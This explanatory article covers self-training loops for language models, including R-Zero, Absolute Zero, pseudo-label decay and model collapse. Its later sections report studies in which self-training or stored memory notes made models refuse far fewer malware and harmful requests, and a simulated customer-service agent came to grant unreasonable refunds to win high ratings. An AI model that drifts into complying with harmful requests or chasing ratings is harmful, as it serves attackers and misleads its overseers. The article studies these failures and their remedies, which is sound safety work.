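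Suppose a straight fence is 100 metres long and has a post every 10 metres, including both ends. A language model asked to count the posts usually answers 10 instead of 11. A system has 1,000 questions of this kind. In each round, it gets ten answers from the model to every question, takes the most common answer as the pseudo-label, and trains the model on that label only if at least eight answers agree. The numbers below are illustrative. The second column is assumed, and the others follow from it if the ten answers are independent.

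| Round | Answers with the mistake | Wrong labels that pass | Correct labels that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 167 | 12 |
| 2 | 75% | 526 | 0 |
| 3 | 90% | 930 | 0 |

In round 1, the filter rejects 82% of the questions, but nearly all the labels that pass are wrong. Training on them makes the mistake more common, so more wrong labels pass in round 2. A stricter filter only delays this. If all ten answers had to agree, about 6 wrong labels per 1,000 questions would pass when the model makes the mistake 60% of the time, and about 349 would pass when it makes the mistake 90% of the time.

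When most of the answers are correct, for example 60%, the same process helps by making correct answers more common. This is why pseudo-labels can raise a model's scores at first and damage the model later, as happened in Wang and colleagues' experiment with mathematics problems.

### R-Zero and Absolute Zero

In that experiment the problems came from an existing collection. Two systems from 2025 have a model write the problems as well. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three steps:

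1. Train the Challenger. The Solver answers each new problem ten times, and p is the share of answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|p − ½|, which is 1 if five answers match, 0.4 if eight match and 0 if all ten do. Near-duplicate problems earn less.
2. Build a dataset. The Challenger writes 8,000 problems, and the Solver's most common answer to each becomes the pseudo-label. The program keeps only problems on which three to seven of the ten answers match it.
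3. Train the Solver. An answer earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.

None of these steps checks whether an answer is correct. The upper limit of seven keeps out confident errors like those in round 3 of the fence example, but it doesn't correct them, because the program discards such problems as too easy.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses one model for both roles and gets the correct answers by running code. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. For example, a program that returns the second-largest number in a list gives 7 for the input 4, 9, 7. The model then has to work out the output, an input that produces a given output, or the program itself. When it has to work out the program, the model sees only half of the example inputs and outputs, but Python tests its answer on all of them. The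 system also runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ.

| | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the problems | The Challenger | The model being trained |
| Answers them | The Solver | The same model |
| Source of the correct answer | A vote among the Solver's answers | Python |
| Problems that earn most | Those on which half the answers agree | Those the model solves rarely, but not never |
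| Answers that earn a reward | Those that match the vote | Those that pass Python's check |

R-Zero labels each problem with the model's most common answer, so if nine out of ten answers agree on the same wrong result, that result becomes the label. Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python, which would reject all nine. Running the code doesn't show whether a problem is worth solving, though, and the system doesn't check the short description the model writes for tasks where the solver has to work out a missing program.

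Both systems improved their models. In Absolute Zero, a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on programs.

R-Zero raised a four-billion-parameter model's mathematics average from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds. According to the *R-Zero* project page, 5.5 of those 6.5 points came in the first round. Problems from an untrained Challenger raised the score only to 44.4, so training the Challenger contributed to the gain. The paper's abstract also reports a gain of 7.5 points in general reasoning, but that average includes mathematics. The table of general benchmarks shows a gain of 4.8 points.

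Absolute Zero's answers were reliable, but it scored only 46.4 in mathematics when Huang and colleagues tested it with the same four-billion-parameter model. R-Zero's problems were closer to the benchmarks, which may have mattered more than its wrong labels over so few rounds.

### The fall in label accuracy

Huang and colleagues measured how many pseudo-labels were correct by using GPT-4o's outputs as the reference answers for one set of problems and Gemini's for another. They also tried a version of R-Zero in which one model played both roles.

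| Round | Score | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Score, one model | Labels correct, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

The two answer keys differ by 14 points in round 3, partly perhaps because the problems differed, but both show a steep fall.

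Much of the fall comes from the problems getting harder. The round 1 Solver answered 59% of the round 1 problems correctly but only 47% of the round 3 problems. The round 3 Solver answered 61% of the round 1 problems correctly, so it had not become worse at those.

Wrong labels don't fully explain the drop in the score either. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after round 1, when 71% of its labels were correct, but the model with 4 billion parameters kept improving until round 3, when only 49% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models may also have lost variety by training only on their own output, but they didn't test this.

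Other researchers have found the same decline with images. VisPlay trains one model to ask questions about images that leave a second model as uncertain as possible. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that VisPlay's estimated label accuracy fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds. The paper proposes using a program to produce the answers instead. A model lists what an image contains, a visual checker tests each claim, such as "the mug is blue", and the program uses the list to write questions and compute their answers. The computation is exact, but an answer can still be wrong if the checker misjudges a claim.

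The decline is not inevitable. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) describes EasyRL, which starts with some labelled problems and adds pseudo-labelled ones. The quality of the pseudo-labels improved over three rounds even as the selected problems got harder. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) modifies R-Zero by showing the Challenger a few human examples and mixing human problems into the Solver's training.

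A loop can also stop improving because it runs out of new material. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains a model to reason about geographical images without labels. The model's test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, but the gains were levelling off by then. Accuracy continued to rise when the pool of training data was repeatedly doubled.

### Model collapse

A model can get worse by training on its own output even if none of that output is wrong. Researchers call this model collapse. Repeatedly fitting a normal distribution (a bell curve) to samples from the previous fit shows how it happens.

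A program draws 100 random numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. It calculates their mean and variance, draws 100 new numbers from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, discards the old numbers and repeats. A sample's numbers lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the calculated variance (dividing by 100) is on average 1% lower than that of the distribution they were drawn from. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original.

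The median run keeps only about 13% of the starting variance, less than the average, because a few runs with a large variance pull the average up. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the average error, but the median still falls to about 36%. Random rises and falls multiply from round to round, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value.

In text, rare phrases disappear first. If a phrase has a 1% chance of appearing in each of 100 sentences, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If none does, a model trained only on those sentences might never produce the phrase.

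In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous model's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept 10% of the original data in every round, performance degraded only slightly.

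In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the experiment discarded data that people would normally keep. They proved that in linear regression, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each new dataset replaces the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error if the data accumulate. Their experiments with text, images and molecules gave similar results.

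Accumulation also works in the normal example. If every fit uses all the numbers so far, the expected variance falls by a fraction 1/(100k²) in round k. These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never drops below 98% of its original value. However, the pool grows to 10,000 numbers after 100 rounds, which requires more computation. If the pool could hold only 100 numbers, using 10 fresh real ones and 90 generated ones per round would keep the expected variance at about 95% of its original value.

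The dispute has continued, partly because the two sides measure different things. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2025) argues that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. A model can collapse in this sense without getting worse from round to round. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) finds eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argues that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions.

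None of this settles what happened in R-Zero. It resembles the setting in which collapse occurs, because it builds a new dataset every round instead of adding to the old one. But it trains for only a few dozen steps, starting from a model already trained on a great deal of human text.

### Judges that share the model's errors

A second model can check pseudo-labels, but it helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and the second model accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It passes 72 correct answers and 2 wrong ones, so under 3% of the labels are wrong. Now suppose it shares half of the first model's mistakes and always accepts those. It still passes 72 correct answers, but it also passes 11 wrong ones, so about 13% of the labels are wrong.

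*Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines five language models from different developers to try to reduce shared errors. A small program learns from 50 labelled texts how to merge the models' answers into one label. A classifier then trains on the merged labels, giving less weight to those that contradict its own earlier predictions. The researchers report results comparable to training on human labels on four text datasets.

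That weighting could also preserve the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier confuses two topics and the five models correct it, the correction counts for less than a label that repeats the confusion. Qi and colleagues found that disagreement was a good sign of a wrong label on their datasets, where the classifier was often right, but it would be less reliable in a subject the classifier had barely learned.

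### Higher scores, fewer refusals

Even when the labels are correct, behaviour that the loop never measures can get worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested the published Absolute Zero models before and after self-training. In the table, "safe responses" are the share of responses to 400 harmful requests that a classifier judged safe. "Malware refusals" are the share of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

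| Model | Safe responses before | After | Malware refusals before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, general | 64.0% | 59.5% | – | – |
| 14B, general | 64.8% | 57.0% | – | – |
| 7B, coding | 70.5% | 63.5% | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| 14B, coding | 66.5% | 60.8% | 32.5% | 5.0% |

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but every model also got worse on two further safety benchmarks. The 7B coding model's average on coding and mathematics had risen by ten points. Python had checked its answers, but the reward did not depend on refusing harmful requests.

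The models' behaviour worsened during self-training, but Shao and colleagues did not compare them with models trained for as long on problems written by people. Ordinary training on code might have had the same effect, so the results do not show that behaviour worsened because the models chose their own problems.

The models in the table also had little safety training to begin with. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started with three small models that refused 96–99% of harmful requests. After 500 steps of self-training, with either Absolute Zero or a method called EVOL-RL, they refused about 70–75%. This is good evidence that the decline also happens in models that start out well protected, though the study still lacks a comparison with ordinary training.

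An agent's behavior can drift without any change to its model. Many agents store notes on past successes and use them in later tasks, so a misleading success can work like a wrong label. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that gave a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. It began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its rate of unsafe responses rose suddenly. In another test, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model refused 99.4% of requests for malicious code without its notes and 54.4% with them.

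In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents notes from harmless tasks only, then tested them on harmful ones. Across seven models and three benchmarks, the agents carried out more harmful tasks with the notes in all 21 comparisons. On one benchmark, the rate for an agent based on GPT-4o rose from 37% to 51% when it collected notes as it worked. In a control that replaced the notes with neutral instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so longer prompts can't explain the rise. The notes describe how to finish a task and rarely show when to refuse one.

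*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) paired each self-modifying assistant with an otherwise identical one that couldn't change its instructions, notes or tools. In some cases, an earlier change led the self-modifying assistant to do something unsafe while the other stayed safe. The self-modifying assistants also usually completed more tasks. Das and colleagues adjusted the tasks to find such failures, so their results show that the failures occur but not how often users would encounter them. Kimi K2.5 was both the judge and one of the three models tested, so the judge and a tested model could share errors here too.

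### How well the remedies work

External verifiers have been the most accurate source of labels. R-Zero's label accuracy fell to about a third when one model both wrote and answered the questions, whereas Absolute Zero gets the right output for every accepted program and input by running the program in Python. But a program can check the answers to only some tasks, and the refusal results show that training on perfectly correct answers can still worsen behavior that those answers don't measure.

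Human data help, but there is weaker evidence that they stop a long decline. Training the four-billion-parameter model on human-labelled problems alone gave a mathematics score of 49.0. Two rounds of R-Zero followed by the same human data gave 51.3, but three rounds gave 49.6. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the combined score was still rising after three rounds. The experiments on model collapse also support keeping real data, but they measure variety and prediction error, not whether a model refuses harmful requests.

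Attempts to repair the damage have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues gave the general 7B model a short round of safety training, which raised its safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64.0%. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes only as references raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added examples of refusals to their agents' notes, which reduced harmful actions but made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

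Liu and colleagues try to prevent the damage instead. They identify the internal features that drive refusals, less than 2% of the total, and add a penalty for changing them during training. They report that this preserves refusals better than adding a safety score to the reward, with little loss of ability. The method requires a starting model that already behaves well and a way to find the right features.

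An independent judge is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the model's. A team has to measure that difference against human answers, as Meta did for SAM 3's AI verifiers.

Tests that the loop never trains on require comparatively few resources, and they exposed most of the failures described here. Human-written benchmarks showed that R-Zero's score fell in round 4, which its own signal, agreement among answers, could not have shown. The tests also need to cover behaviour outside the target, and random audits can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for.

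If such tests show that a new version is worse, a team can roll back to an earlier one. Shao and colleagues recommend rollback but did not test it. In R-Zero, going back from round 4 to round 3 would have recovered 2.6 points. However, a team that tested only coding and mathematics would have had no reason to roll back the model that almost stopped refusing to write malware. Waymo keeps its release decision outside the learning loop partly to catch what the loop misses. A rollback also has to cover the data, because an earlier model can develop the same fault if it trains again on the same wrong labels or uses the same notes about refunds.
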